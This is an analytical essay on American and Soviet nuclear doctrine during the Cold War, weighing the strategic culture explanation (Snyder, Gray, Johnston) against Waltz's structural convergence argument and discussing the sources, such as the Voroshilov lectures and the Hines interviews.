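# Strategic culture and structural convergence in American and Soviet nuclear doctrine

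## The two arsenals and how their doctrines are known

Between 1945 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons against each other, and each worked out, mostly in secret, how it would use them. From the 1970s on, Western analysts disagreed about Soviet doctrine. Some thought Soviet leaders and officers had their own way of thinking about nuclear war and explained it by strategic culture, the lasting beliefs and habits about the use of force that a state's security elite acquires from its history and institutions. Others saw structural convergence, in which rival states' practices grow more alike because the states face the same competition and the same technology. The dispute has outlived the Soviet Union, and the question of whether rivals facing the same danger come to treat it alike matters again now that the United States and China are competing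 over advanced artificial intelligence.

Distinguishing four terms helps avoid comparing unlike things, such as an American speech and a Soviet field manual. Doctrine is a state's settled view of what its forces are for and how it would use them. Declaratory policy is what a government says in public about when and how it would use nuclear weapons. Employment policy is what its war plans actually provide for, and force posture is the number, type, basing and readiness of its weapons. Soviet writers used "doctrine" more formally than Americans did, dividing it into a political side, which covered the purposes of a war, and a "military-technical" side, which covered how to fight it. A doctrine could therefore have a defensive aim but rely heavily on offensive methods.

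Soviet policy on first use shows how far public declarations and internal instructions can differ. In 1974 the Communist Party's Central Committee instructed the armed forces that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The government did not pledge this publicly until June 1982, so for eight years its declared policy was less restrained than the instruction to the armed forces. Raymond Garthoff, a historian of Soviet strategy at the Brookings Institution in Washington, gives both dates in his introduction to the lecture notes that Wardak (1989) compiled in *The Voroshilov Lectures*. He adds that Soviet officers did not count a strike as "first use" if the enemy had already decided to use nuclear weapons, and the lectures taught them to strike in that case in a European war if the situation allowed. The instruction therefore left room for a strike that an outsider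 would have called first use.

Counterforce means targeting the other side's weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Its usual purpose is damage limitation, which means reducing the harm one's own country would suffer, either by destroying enemy weapons or by defending against them. War-fighting means preparing to use nuclear weapons to military advantage if deterrence fails, rather than relying only on the threat of punishment.

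Preemption means striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike. The American war plan provided for it too. An official history of the plan, quoted in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya 2009), defines preemption as launching "in response to unequivocal strategic warning" of an attack. Launch under attack, which many sources call launch on warning, means firing after sensors have detected enemy missiles but before the missiles land. The Soviet term was "retaliatory-meeting strike", which *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) treats as equivalent. A second strike is retaliation after absorbing an attack.

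Mutual assured destruction means that each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Parity means that their strategic nuclear forces are roughly equal. Neither implies the other. A state with far fewer weapons than its rival may still be able to destroy it in a second strike, and two equal arsenals may both be vulnerable to a first strike.

### The strategic balance, 1945 to 1991

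The United States had the bomb alone until 1949 and a large lead for about fifteen years after that, though American officials did not always believe they were ahead. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence forecast up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961. The actual number that year was four, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1984 to 1988, acknowledged in an interview printed in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) that in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, his country could not have retaliated massively against an American attack.

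That changed in the late 1960s. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers deployed from 1963 to 1965 and 1,450 in 1971. By the mid-1970s the two sides had rough parity, though their strengths differed. The Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, while the United States had more accurate missiles and submarines that were much harder to find. The United States had also been first to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile.

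The rivalry intensified again in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Europe, and from 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe in reply. President Reagan announced a missile defence programme the same year. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to scrap their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

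### What analysts could read and count before 1990

Western analysts had no access to the Politburo's deliberations or the General Staff's war plans, so they relied on substitute sources. Much of the argument about Soviet doctrine depended on which of these sources each analyst trusted.

The books and articles that Soviet officers published openly were the easiest sources to get. They show the vocabulary, the general principles and the line that the leadership wanted readers at home and abroad to accept, but they are poor evidence of employment policy. Hines describes two Soviet textbooks on tactics from 1966, edited by the same general. The open one dealt mostly with nuclear war, while the secret one dealt entirely with conventional war under the threat of enemy nuclear use, so anyone who relied on the open book had the emphasis backwards. The Soviet military did not openly print the secret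 book's formulas until 1982. Public statements could also mislead. Soviet spokesmen called limited nuclear war impossible, which Garthoff thinks was partly meant to dissuade the West from planning one.

A better source was *Military Thought*, the journal of the General Staff. Its cover restricted it to generals, admirals and officers, and it stayed classified until 1989, according to the Max Planck Digital Library. The journal also had a more restricted secret collection, and in 1960 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, added a top-secret one for army commanders and their superiors. A Soviet official passed the top-secret collection to the Americans, and the CIA translated the editors' preface (CIA 1961). The editors wanted "sharp, controversial" articles that would overcome antiquated views, and a standing notice stated that each article expressed only its author's opinion. The articles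 show which problems worried senior officers and what they were prepared to argue among themselves. But an article advocating some use of nuclear weapons is not evidence that the General Staff had adopted it, and may even be evidence that it had not.

The Voroshilov Academy lectures are much stronger evidence of settled doctrine. The academy, in Moscow, trained the officers who went on to run the Soviet armed forces. Ghulam Dastagir Wardak, an Afghan lieutenant colonel, attended from 1973 to 1975 and secretly wrote down what he heard, filling hundreds of pages by hand, mostly in Dari. He wanted the Afghan army to teach its own officers and depend less on Soviet advisers. After the communist coup of 1978, the new regime jailed him three times. He kept the notes hidden, fought in the resistance and brought the notes to the United States in 1981. American intelligence analysts worked with them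 for several years before they were published.

The lectures give the doctrine that rising officers had to learn, rather than actual war plans. They are at the "Secret" level and include planning figures. For example, an offensive in the main European theatre would run 1,200 to 1,800 kilometres deep and take 25 to 30 days. Garthoff judges the lectures a valid guide to Soviet doctrine up to the mid-1980s, but not to what the leadership would have decided about war and peace. Wardak left out the naval material because it was of no use to Afghanistan, and the academy's teachers may have kept the most sensitive matters out of the classroom because foreign officers attended.

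The weapons themselves were also evidence. Radar stations picked up missile tests, and from 1961 satellite photographs let analysts count launchers. This was the hardest evidence anyone had about force posture, but it did not show why the weapons had been built, so analysts relied on assumptions. Garthoff recalls that American estimates leaned towards the worst plausible case, on the view that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only provide extra insurance. Analysts hardly ever acknowledged that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. According to Hines, they also assumed that the Soviet military, like the American, decided what it needed and industry supplied it. His interviewees described something closer to industry deciding what to build and the military accepting it. If they were right, a large and varied arsenal is weak evidence of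 an aggressive strategy.

### The Hines interviews

John Hines, a retired American army officer, had spent about nine years in the intelligence and defence-policy offices where these arguments took place. Around 1990 he began interviewing the people in Moscow who could settle them. The work produced two overlapping texts in 1995, a report by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and his doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. They are the main source for what Soviet planners later said they had believed.

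The thesis prints interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side. They include Akhromeev and other General Staff officers, commanders and analysts from the Strategic Rocket Forces, missile industry managers, and Party officials such as Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser in the Central Committee department that oversaw defence production. It also has interviews with seven Americans, among them the former defence secretaries James Schlesinger and Harold Brown, so that Hines could compare what each side had believed about the other with what the other now said.

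He took some care to keep the interviewees from influencing each other's answers. As far as he could, he asked everyone the same questions, interviewed people alone, did not tell them what others had said, and chose them from institutions that had quarrelled with each other. He interviewed most of them more than once, in some cases over three or four years, and compared the results with the Voroshilov lectures and *Military Thought*. The interviewees contradicted each other on details, such as how many minutes a missile took to launch, but largely agreed on the broad lines of strategy.

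Hines and colleagues preferred to tape and transcribe their interviews, but many interviewees disliked the recorder, especially in the first years, and some records are based on notes or on a summary the interviewer wrote from memory soon afterwards. A striking phrase in the BDM volume may therefore be Hines's wording as much as the speaker's. The interviews also vary in coverage because some men answered the questions while others simply talked.

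Interviews rely on memory, which is an obvious weakness, and there is at least one clear example. Kataev said that the American MX missile was already a sign in the mid-1960s that Washington was preparing a first strike. When Hines objected that the programme dated from the 1970s, Kataev told him he was wrong and said that Soviet intelligence had come across the name possibly as early as 1963. He may have been remembering something real, but an interviewer cannot tell from the answer alone whether a fear belongs to 1965 or to 1980, and an argument about how beliefs changed depends heavily on such dates.

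Self-justification is harder to detect. The KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky reported that Soviet officials seriously expected an American nuclear attack in the early 1980s. Akhromeev called this a self-serving falsification and said that war had not seemed imminent. But General Gelii Batenin, who worked for Akhromeev in the same office at the time, told Hines that he knew the alarm well and could not remember a tenser period since the Cuban crisis. Their accounts conflict, so one of them was wrong or was protecting something.

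Institutional loyalty also colours the testimony. General Staff officers had reason to blame the weapons industry for the size of the arsenal, and they did. Their charge is more credible because Kataev, who was on the other side of that dispute, supported much of it. Burr and Savranskaya report that Andrew Marshall, the head of the office that paid for the study, was still not persuaded.

The most serious imbalance is the dependence on one man, Colonel General Andrian Danilevich. He joined the General Staff in 1964, served there for 26 years, and in the 1970s led the team that wrote its three-volume directive on strategy. His fellow generals considered him perhaps the most credible single authority on the subject. He gave Hines seven of the interviews in the thesis, which fill about 70 of some 200 pages of testimony. He was about as good a source as one could find on what the General Staff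 taught and planned, but he was describing a doctrine that he had largely written himself, and he knew the political leaders only from a subordinate's position. Hines called him a "very important collaborator", which is generous credit but also a reason for caution about his testimony.

Hines had a stake in the question. In the 1980s he had argued, inside the American government, against the school that credited Soviet leaders with a plan to fight and win a nuclear war, and he admits that the dispute led him to overstate his case at the time. He concluded, against that school, that Soviet leaders had not expected to win in any meaningful sense and that the officers who preferred to strike first doubted that they could. He counted his own long experience among the most important checks on what he heard, and he had helped edit the Voroshilov lectures, which he used as another check. None of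 this makes the findings wrong, and because the lectures date from the 1970s, nobody could have adjusted them to suit the interviews. The testimony deserves a good deal of trust where the lectures agree with interviewees from rival institutions, but less on private motives, where there is no other evidence to check it against.

Documents might have filled that gap, but Hines repeatedly tried and failed to get into the Central Committee and Defence Ministry archives. Almost nothing later than 1963 was open, which excluded the whole period he was studying. He argued that interviews were in some respects better than documents, because files rarely record why people acted as they did. Burr and Savranskaya note that historians might dispute this. They also list questions they would still ask the Soviet officials, including whether those officials had ever considered how the Soviet posture looked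 from Washington.

### What has opened since

Most of the material released since the early 1990s is American. CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* describes the release of several hundred intelligence estimates on the Soviet Union by 1993, and of 80 more on its strategic forces in November 1994. The agency later put its translations of secret Soviet articles online as *Soviet and Warsaw Pact Military Journals*. The BDM report became public only in 2009, with cuts. By then an appeals panel had also released more of the official histories of the American war plan, so part of American employment policy is now public. For example, the plan for 1962 marked 1,043 points for attack, 706 of them in the Soviet Union.

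The Soviet side has no comparable release. East German papers on Warsaw Pact exercises appeared in the early 1990s but did not end the argument. Some analysts read them as proof of a first-strike policy, while Hines and his co-authors thought these analysts had mistaken preemption for a first strike. Former officials talked again at conferences in Georgia in 1994 and Stockholm in 2006, and Vitalii Tsygichko, a military analyst whom Hines had interviewed, published a book in Moscow in 2005 on the models behind Soviet planning. More recently, Soviet teaching texts have gone on sale. East View's *Soviet Military Declassified*, a 2026 publisher's catalogue, offers 123 volumes from the strategy department of the General Staff Academy, where Wardak took his notes.

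## The strategic culture argument

From 1974 American planners drew up limited nuclear options, plans for small, selective nuclear strikes meant to leave room for bargaining. These could work only if a Soviet leader who saw a few warheads land on, say, a group of airfields recognised that the United States was holding back and decided to hold back too. Jack Snyder, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, thought American strategists were taking this for granted. His short report for the US Air Force, *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), introduced the term "strategic culture", which his side of the dispute has used ever since.

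Snyder used "strategic culture" to mean all the ideas, ingrained emotional reactions and "patterns of habitual behavior" that members of a country's strategic community learn by instruction or imitation and share with each other. This community was the small group of people who worked professionally on nuclear strategy, and he was making no claim about the Russian character. He spoke of culture rather than policy because habits acquired in training last much longer than a policy, which a new leader can quickly drop.

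He identified historical, institutional and political causes. Russia had a long history of invasion and insecurity, and the men who ran the Soviet forces in the 1970s remembered June 1941. Long nuclear inferiority had also left the country with too few missiles to hold many in reserve. Institutionally, American civilians, many of them at RAND and trained in economics or game theory, had developed the idea of nuclear war as a kind of violent bargaining, while professional officers did almost all the strategic thinking in the Soviet Union. These officers preferred to limit damage by destroying the enemy's weapons, which they could control, rather than by trusting the enemy to show restraint. Politically, a secretive one-party state gave outsiders little chance to challenge what the officers taught.

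Snyder argued that American ideas of limited nuclear war conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs. From this he concluded only that Soviet leaders "may not abide" by American notions of restraint in choosing targets and weapons, not that they would escalate.

Snyder also attached three caveats to his forecast. The evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous. Even deep beliefs could change, though slowly, as technology and other circumstances changed. And in a crisis, the temptations and constraints of the moment might matter as much as doctrine. These caveats are sensible, but they make the forecast hard to refute. Snyder could have attributed Soviet restraint in a limited nuclear war to the situation, and a lack of restraint to the culture. The testable part of his argument is about what the Soviet military believed and prepared for before any crisis began.

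### The argument step by step

With the Soviet details removed, the argument has four premises:

1. A state's security elite forms its beliefs about the use of force in a particular history.
2. Academies, staffs and ministries pass these beliefs on to people who did not live through that history.
3. The beliefs persist after the conditions that produced them have changed.
4. In a crisis, the beliefs lead decision-makers to choose differently from people with other beliefs who face the same situation.

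If all of this is true, an American who asks himself what he would do in the Soviet position will often get the wrong answer.

Historical explanations of a country's beliefs are suspect because an analyst can nearly always find an episode that fits. In the Soviet case it is not even clear which history counts. According to *Russian Strategic Culture in Retrospect*, published in the Moscow journal *Russia in Global Affairs* in 2024, the tsarist elite had absorbed European ideas of peace, diplomacy and military planning since the late eighteenth century. The revolution of 1917 then brought in people with a fundamentally different political experience, who "reinvented" the country's strategic culture. If so, centuries of Russian insecurity explain rather little. A defender of Snyder can fairly reply that his argument needs only the history that formed the Soviet officer corps, from the civil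 war to the 1960s. But a culture that one revolution could remake, and that was barely fifty years old, looks less durable than one with roots in medieval Muscovy.

The transmission of beliefs is the best-documented part of the argument, because the notes that Wardak took at the Voroshilov Academy record it happening in a classroom. But the notes do not show whether the officers' beliefs were peculiarly Soviet. Armies in many countries like the offensive, because it lets them choose the time and place of battle and justifies larger forces. Snyder later made much of this objection himself. In his 1984 book on the war plans of 1914, *The Ideology of the Offensive*, he found that the French, German and Russian general staffs had all committed themselves to attacking, and he traced this largely to the interests and outlook of military organisations. The three countries had very different histories,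 so national culture is unlikely to explain the preference they shared. One reply is that organisations only have such influence where nobody restrains them, and Soviet officers had fewer civilian rivals than American ones. But this explains doctrine by who held power over it, and culture adds little to that explanation.

The strategic culture argument depends most on the claim that beliefs persist, since without it culture is just another name for adaptation to circumstances. Many Western analysts thought the Soviet case proved this claim. McConnell (1985), in *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*, described a "widespread view" that Soviet strategic doctrine had hardly changed since the early 1960s and still centred on fighting and winning an all-out nuclear war, although by then the Soviet Union had gone from marked inferiority to parity. As his title suggests,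 McConnell himself was writing about change. Snyder's caveat allowed for slow change, but outside observers can't distinguish a slowly changing culture from a bureaucracy that adapts late unless someone specifies how slow the cultural change should be.

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who became the concept's most persistent defender, came closest to saying how long a strategic culture must last. In *Strategic culture as context* (Gray 1999) he wrote that if people can significantly reshape something within a decade, "culture" is too grand a word for it. A few pages later, however, he describes a radical change in Soviet ideology in the mid to late 1980s that transformed Soviet foreign policy. American military capabilities had not changed to match, so a shift in the balance of power cannot easily explain the transformation. The episode therefore suggests that ideas matter, but also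 that they can change faster than Gray's standard allows. Gray could answer that Gorbachev changed the ideology and left the deeper strategic culture alone, but he would then need some way of telling the two apart.

Gray thought that in a crisis, leaders facing the destruction of their country were more likely to follow established doctrine than to abandon it. Citing Robert Bathurst, a naval intelligence officer turned political scientist, he argued that people who have no time to study a problem fall back on what they already know and feel to be right, which Bathurst called "cultural instinct". A leader can also order only what his staff has prepared, so beliefs built into war plans ten years earlier narrow his options whether or not he shares those beliefs. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so the evidence is indirect, and it is also mixed. Warner (1989), in *Soviet Concepts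 and Capabilities for Limited Nuclear War*, found that Soviet writers were interested in limiting nuclear use for military and political reasons but rejected the idea of fighting a highly limited nuclear war.

### Ethnocentrism, contrasts and national style

Other writers of the late 1970s reached conclusions close to Snyder's, and later critics have tended to treat them as one school. But their claims differed, and evidence that would refute one might not refute another.

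Ken Booth, a scholar of strategy at Aberystwyth, was mainly concerned with the analysts. In *Strategy and Ethnocentrism* (1979), he argued that strategists habitually saw other countries through the assumptions of their own and were surprisingly incurious about the people they planned to fight or deter. An ethnocentric analyst assumes, without checking, that a Soviet general reasons like an American professor. Booth's criticism would stand even if the general did reason that way, because the analyst would have been right only by luck.

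Fritz Ermarth, who worked as a Soviet specialist at both RAND and the CIA, compared the two sides in his 1978 article "Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought" under five headings: the consequences of all-out nuclear war, deterrence, stability, the relation between intercontinental and regional war, and the limiting of a conflict once it had started. The list was useful for identifying differences such as the one over regional war. Americans treated intercontinental weapons as "strategic" and weapons in Europe or Asia as a separate matter. Soviet planners had enemies along their borders, so they also considered a missile in West Germany strategic if it could hit Soviet territory. Geography can explain this difference without a theory of culture. Ermarth's list could be accurate throughout and still leave open whether culture, geography or the state of the arsenals explained the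 contrasts it described.

Benjamin Lambeth, another RAND analyst, described two camps that disagreed about how to read Soviet military writings. Lambeth (1978), *How to Think About Soviet Military Doctrine*, was a paper for a Harvard seminar. One camp held that Soviet officers meant what they wrote, that their declared belief in preparing to fight and win a nuclear war explained the weapons they were buying, and that American defence planning should start from there. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, had just given this view its best-known statement. The other camp held that the writings came from professional soldiers and did not reflect the real views of the Politburo, which would make the decisions. On this account, programme momentum, bureaucratic politics, technology and reactions to foreign threats drove Soviet weapons programmes, as they did in every modern industrial power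 including the United States, and officers used doctrine to argue for the weapons they wanted in budget fights.

Lambeth leaned towards the first camp but thought both were partly right. He argued that doctrine showed how the leadership generally thought about deterrence: what made it work, what forces it required, and what those forces should do if it failed. He found no Soviet counterpart to the American idea that a fixed capacity for retaliation was enough. Soviet writers wanted a deterrent under their own control that did not rely on the enemy's rationality and good will, and they set no level of forces at which they would have to stop. But doctrine revealed much less about the motives behind Soviet behaviour, and Lambeth warned that anyone who read it as a master plan could be badly misled. He thought much about Soviet intentions could not be known from either the writings or the weapons.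 Hines later heard that the weapons industry had helped shape the arsenal, which supports Lambeth's caution.

In *Nuclear Strategy and National Style*, a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, Gray (1981) made the most sweeping claim, that the United States and the Soviet Union each had a "national style" in nuclear strategy that history and sociology could explain. He wrote that the United States had designed its forces, doctrine and arms control proposals to deal with "a substantially fictional Soviet Union". The real Soviet Union, he argued, did not share the American approach to deterrence, had no similar idea of strategic stability, dismissed American theories of controlled escalation and saw arms control talks as a chance to gain an advantage.

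Gray thought national culture shaped American as well as Soviet nuclear thinking, and half of his study is about the peculiarities of Americans. In his account, oceans had protected them from invasion, so they had little practical sense of what fighting a nuclear war on their own territory would involve. They believed that good causes triumph, that the United States could out-produce any enemy, and that other peoples would soon come to share American ideas. They were governed by lawyers and elected politicians whose skill in domestic procedure was poor preparation for dealing with men who had survived Stalin's purges. Gray also considered "escalation", in which each side moves up a ladder and pauses to negotiate, a Western invention. He thought the Soviet Union would approach nuclear war "as war pure and simple".

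This symmetry makes his version more consistent than many others, because if culture shapes strategy at all, it must shape everyone's. The symmetry also removes the neutral standard by which an American analyst might call Soviet doctrine backward or irrational, as some did. Mutual assured destruction becomes one country's interpretation of nuclear weapons, and the Soviets could disagree with it without misunderstanding the weapons.

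Gray compared five possible American postures and recommended one that combined offensive forces with defences to limit damage to the United States. He wrote that American planners should give as much attention to protecting their own country as to destroying Soviet assets. He also judged that Soviet leaders feared for the survival of the Soviet state more than for the lives of its citizens, so deterrence should threaten the state. In the early 1980s American advocates of war-fighting strategies drew on similar generalisations about Soviet culture. Gray's recommendation is hard to reconcile with his theory. He was urging the United States to adopt something like the habits he attributed to its rival, and he evidently thought it could do so within a few years. If a good argument can persuade the Pentagon to change that much, national style is not much of an obstacle to convergence.

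Gray's account of the Soviet side has a further problem, because it offers two explanations that lead to different expectations. He dated the great break in modern statecraft to 1917 rather than 1945 because he saw the Soviet Union as a revolutionary state that denied the legitimacy of the other great powers. But he also traced its attitude to military power to Russian tradition. The Soviet approach to nuclear weapons should have changed when Soviet leaders gave up their revolutionary ideology if that was its cause, but should have outlasted the Soviet leadership if it came from Russian tradition.

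### The charge of circularity

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies China, published the most damaging criticism of this literature in 1995, aimed at its definition of culture. Snyder had included "patterns of habitual behavior" in culture, and Gray had done much the same. But if a state's behaviour is part of its culture, the culture cannot explain the behaviour.

Suppose an analyst infers from the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, which can destroy American missile silos, that it has a war-fighting culture. If he then uses that culture to explain why it is building the missiles, his explanation is circular and adds no information. It also can't be proved wrong, because if the Soviet Union had built only submarines for retaliation, he would have inferred a different culture to match.

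Johnston also objected that the early writers included geography, technology, ideology and past conduct in "culture", although each of these could explain a strategic choice by itself and they might well favor different choices. Such a broad concept left no other explanations to test it against. He thought the early work was deterministic too, because it seemed to assume that one national way of thinking led to one kind of action.

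His remedy was to confine culture to ideas. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023), a set of lecture slides, still uses the scheme he worked out in the 1990s. It defines a strategic culture as a set of taken-for-granted ideas about what military force is for and how well it works, which leads people to rank some strategies above others. The analyst asks how common an elite thinks conflict is in human affairs, how far it sees disputes as zero-sum, with one side's gain the other's loss, and how effective it thinks violence is. An elite that sees conflict as very common, disputes as strongly zero-sum and violence as very effective is hyper-militarist, and one with the opposite views is hyper-pacifist. The analyst looks for these views in the metaphors, historical analogies and rules of thumb that people use without arguing for them, and also notes the ones they never use. The analyst then tests whether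 the ranking predicts what the state did better than its material circumstances do.

Johnston applied this to Ming dynasty China and found two strategic cultures. One had roots in Confucian writing and stated ideals. Ming officials acted on the other, which he called *parabellum* after the Latin saying "if you want peace, prepare for war". It closely resembled the power politics of European states. He concluded that strategic culture might well have an observable effect on behaviour without being unique to any one country.

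This means that culture could shape both doctrines without making them different, a point that participants on both sides of the American-Soviet dispute tended to miss. If Soviet marshals and American air force generals gave the same answers to Johnston's three questions, a cultural theory would predict that they would plan alike. Similarity between the doctrines would therefore not refute the influence of culture, nor would a difference establish it.

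Gray replied in 1999 that no one could separate culture from behaviour and measure the effect of one on the other. He compared a scholar who tried to a doctor who treats the body and the mind as entirely separate. He described culture as the context of strategy, meaning both what surrounds a decision and, in an older sense of the word, what weaves things together. Because human beings make every strategic decision and all human beings have a culture, he argued, no explanation of strategy could exclude it. He called this a "methodologically appalling truth" but seemed untroubled by it. He held that the purpose of studying culture was to understand what an observed action meant, and he thought the concept was poorly suited to predicting the next one.

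Gray's best example is Britain in the First World War. The British thought of themselves as a naval power, yet between 1914 and 1918 they raised a mass army and fought on the continent. Gray used culture to explain why this role felt so foreign to the British and why so many of them decided afterwards that their country must never do it again. He did not use it to explain the decision itself, which went against that culture. The argument is persuasive because it connects a belief that existed before the war to an attitude that appeared after it, and a historian could test that connection against the evidence. In this respect it is closer to Johnston's rules than Gray's theory was.

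Gray also conceded that the early writers, himself included, had sometimes been careless about how a cultural preference led to an action, and had probably overstated their case because it was new. They had meant to remind American officials that the enemy was Soviet and Russian, not an interchangeable "superpower B". He accepted that one country could have several strategic cultures, that a culture could harm the state that held it, and that it might be better to keep the word "culture" for ideas and call the behaviour "style". This distinction would have answered most of Johnston's objection, but Gray did not keep to it.

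Johnston answered within months. According to Stuart Poore's review of the exchange, *What is the context?* (Poore 2003), Johnston's main point was that when Gray allowed that states sometimes act against their culture, he "accidentally" conceded that behaviour and culture are separable, which makes it possible to test for the influence of each. Poore agreed that Gray was inconsistent, because Gray could not claim that culture is everywhere and also list geography and technology as forces acting on strategy from outside culture. But unlike Johnston, Poore wanted Gray to resolve the inconsistency by accepting "context all the way down", so that material facts have no meaning apart from the culture that interprets them. He admitted that the result was a tautology and thought it unavoidable. He also objected that Johnston had not explained how anyone could measure a culture or say why one prevails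 over another.

Johnston's argument is stronger than Poore's for the American-Soviet dispute. The historical question is whether Soviet doctrine differed from American doctrine and, if so, whether beliefs peculiar to the Soviet elite caused the difference. An account in which culture accompanies every possible outcome cannot answer that question. Poore's approach may still help a historian who already knows what happened and wants to know how it looked to those involved. Johnston's test requires evidence of belief that is independent of the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and the Voroshilov lectures provide it for the Soviet Union. An analyst can use them to predict Soviet forces and exercises in the decade after 1975, and then ask whether geography, technology and the American arsenal would have led to the same predictions.

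The early work was also more testable than Johnston claimed. Michael Desch, another political scientist, judged the Cold War literature on culture largely discredited, but he praised it for making clear predictions that others could check. Gray liked to point out that his critics accused him of opposite faults. Both critics had a point, because Snyder's forecast about limited nuclear war was specific enough to test, but the general concept he attached to it was not.

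Snyder, who had introduced the term, became one of the sceptics. In a 1990 chapter, "The Concept of Strategic Culture: Caveat Emptor", he explained that he had chosen the word "culture" to make the narrow point that training and institutions tend to preserve a distinctive approach to strategy after the original circumstances have gone. He had not meant to start a search for the national essence of Russian strategy. He warned that cultural explanations were vague and that analysts should use them only for differences that more concrete explanations, such as a state's situation or the interests of its organisations, could not account for.

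### Russia, China and the present form of the argument

The concept has nonetheless prospered. This April the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, reprinted an essay by Gray that it had also issued in 2021 (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021). In it, Gray reported that the defence community had officially adopted strategic culture "after years in the wilderness". He was uneasy about this success and warned against treating culture as a philosopher's stone that would turn ignorance into knowledge. He also dismissed the dispute over whether to include behaviour in the definition as important only to theorists. Many scholars seem to have set the dispute aside. NSI's *Strategic Culture* (2023), a literature review by an American consultancy, proposed a definition that it considered close to the consensus and that still includes "patterned behaviors".

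Booth worried that analysts would assume a rival thinks as they do. Johnston now worries that analysts who have learned to avoid this mistake may instead assume that a rival thinks as differently as possible, which he calls "maximum difference imaging". He considers Americans and Chinese especially prone to it. Americans tend to credit the Chinese with a special talent for deception and long-term planning, while the Chinese describe the Americans as bent on hegemony and themselves as inherently peaceful. He advises analysts to stop attaching national names to strategic cultures, to expect several within one country, and to remember that a rival's dominant culture can change or may turn out to resemble their own.

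Linda Bachg, a staff officer at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, and Daniel Kroth of the University of California, Berkeley, warn NATO against expecting China to behave like Russia as its arsenal grows. In *The Illusion of Convergence* (2025), published in the centre's journal, they argue that the two countries' doctrines will still differ even if their arsenals come to look alike. They put the Russian stockpile at 4,309 warheads and the Chinese one at about 600, with estimates of 750 to 1,500 for 2035.

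Bachg and Kroth give reasons similar to Snyder's. Soviet planners built their nuclear forces after a devastating war on their own soil, with no natural barrier in the west, and prepared to fight a nuclear war as well as to deter one. China's planners in the 1960s were farther from their enemies and wanted protection from nuclear blackmail, for which a small retaliatory force would be enough. The countries' institutions also differ, since Russia inherited competing design bureaus and a strong professional military, while the Chinese Communist Party keeps its weapons programmes and missile force under tighter control. Bachg and Kroth suggest that in a crisis the Russian system might decide faster and delegate more readily.

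China says it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, but Bachg and Kroth concede that nobody knows whether it would keep to that in a serious conflict. They also note that recent changes in its forces suggest Chinese planners may be rethinking what the weapons are for.

Part of their case is compatible with structural convergence. Distance from one's enemies is a material fact, and any two states with such different borders might plan differently whatever their officers had learned. Russia and China are also partners at present, and neither builds its forces chiefly against the other, so there is no strong reason to expect rivalry to make them alike. A comparison between China and the United States would separate the two arguments. If China reached rough parity with the United States and still kept its forces for retaliation alone, that would be hard to explain without its leaders'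 beliefs. If it instead acquired counterforce missiles and a plan for launch under attack, its force would look much more like the product of competition.

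## The structural convergence argument

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, gave the best-known reason to expect rivals to grow alike in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them, so each must protect itself, and its safety depends partly on what the others do. If one state finds a better way to fight, its rivals must match it or risk defeat. In Waltz's example, the main continental powers and Japan copied Prussia's general staff system after its victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870. Britain and the United States did not, which he attributed to their distance from the competition. He expected the major powers' weapons, and even their strategies, to become increasingly alike.

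Waltz thought competition pushed states to become alike in their diplomacy as well as their armies. The Bolsheviks took power intending to overthrow the existing order of states, yet by 1922 their diplomats were bargaining at the Genoa conference much as other diplomats did. Gray treated 1917 as the great break in modern statecraft, but on Waltz's account competition had largely reversed it within five years.

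Waltz also made a weaker claim about sameness. In a passage excerpted in the study notes *Waltz Theory of International Politics*, he wrote that "so long as anarchy endures, states remain like units", meaning only that every state is an autonomous political unit with similar tasks. Luxembourg and the Soviet Union were alike in that sense, so the likeness implies nothing about nuclear doctrine, and the convergence argument depends instead on the claim about competition.

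States have reason to copy each other because innovation is hard and risky, while a proven practice costs less to adopt. Defense Priorities, an American foreign policy research group, makes this point citing Waltz and adds that governments at peace study other countries' wars for clues. But no two nuclear powers have used nuclear weapons on each other, so governments have had no such war to study. They can test a missile by flying it, but have no comparable way to test a plan for fighting a nuclear war. Waltz's reasoning therefore gives stronger grounds to expect states to copy each other's weapons than their war plans.

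### How armies copy, and why they delay

Most research on military emulation is about conventional armies. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff define emulation as "importing new tools and ways of war through imitation of other military organizations". RealClearWorld's *Emulation and Military Change in Russia* (2020), which quotes this definition, notes that scholars generally apply it to allies or coalition partners. Rivals have to copy from a distance, without the instructors and manuals that allies can lend each other.

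Resende-Santos (2007), in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, extended Waltz's theory to explain why countries imitate each other's military systems. He studied Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which built modern mass armies on European models around the start of the twentieth century. Chile had hired German officers in the 1880s, its rival Argentina later hired some too, and Brazil brought in a French mission after the First World War. Much of the similarity between the Chilean and Argentine armies thus came from learning from Germany, which had a record of victory, whereas the two nuclear superpowers had no such shared teacher.

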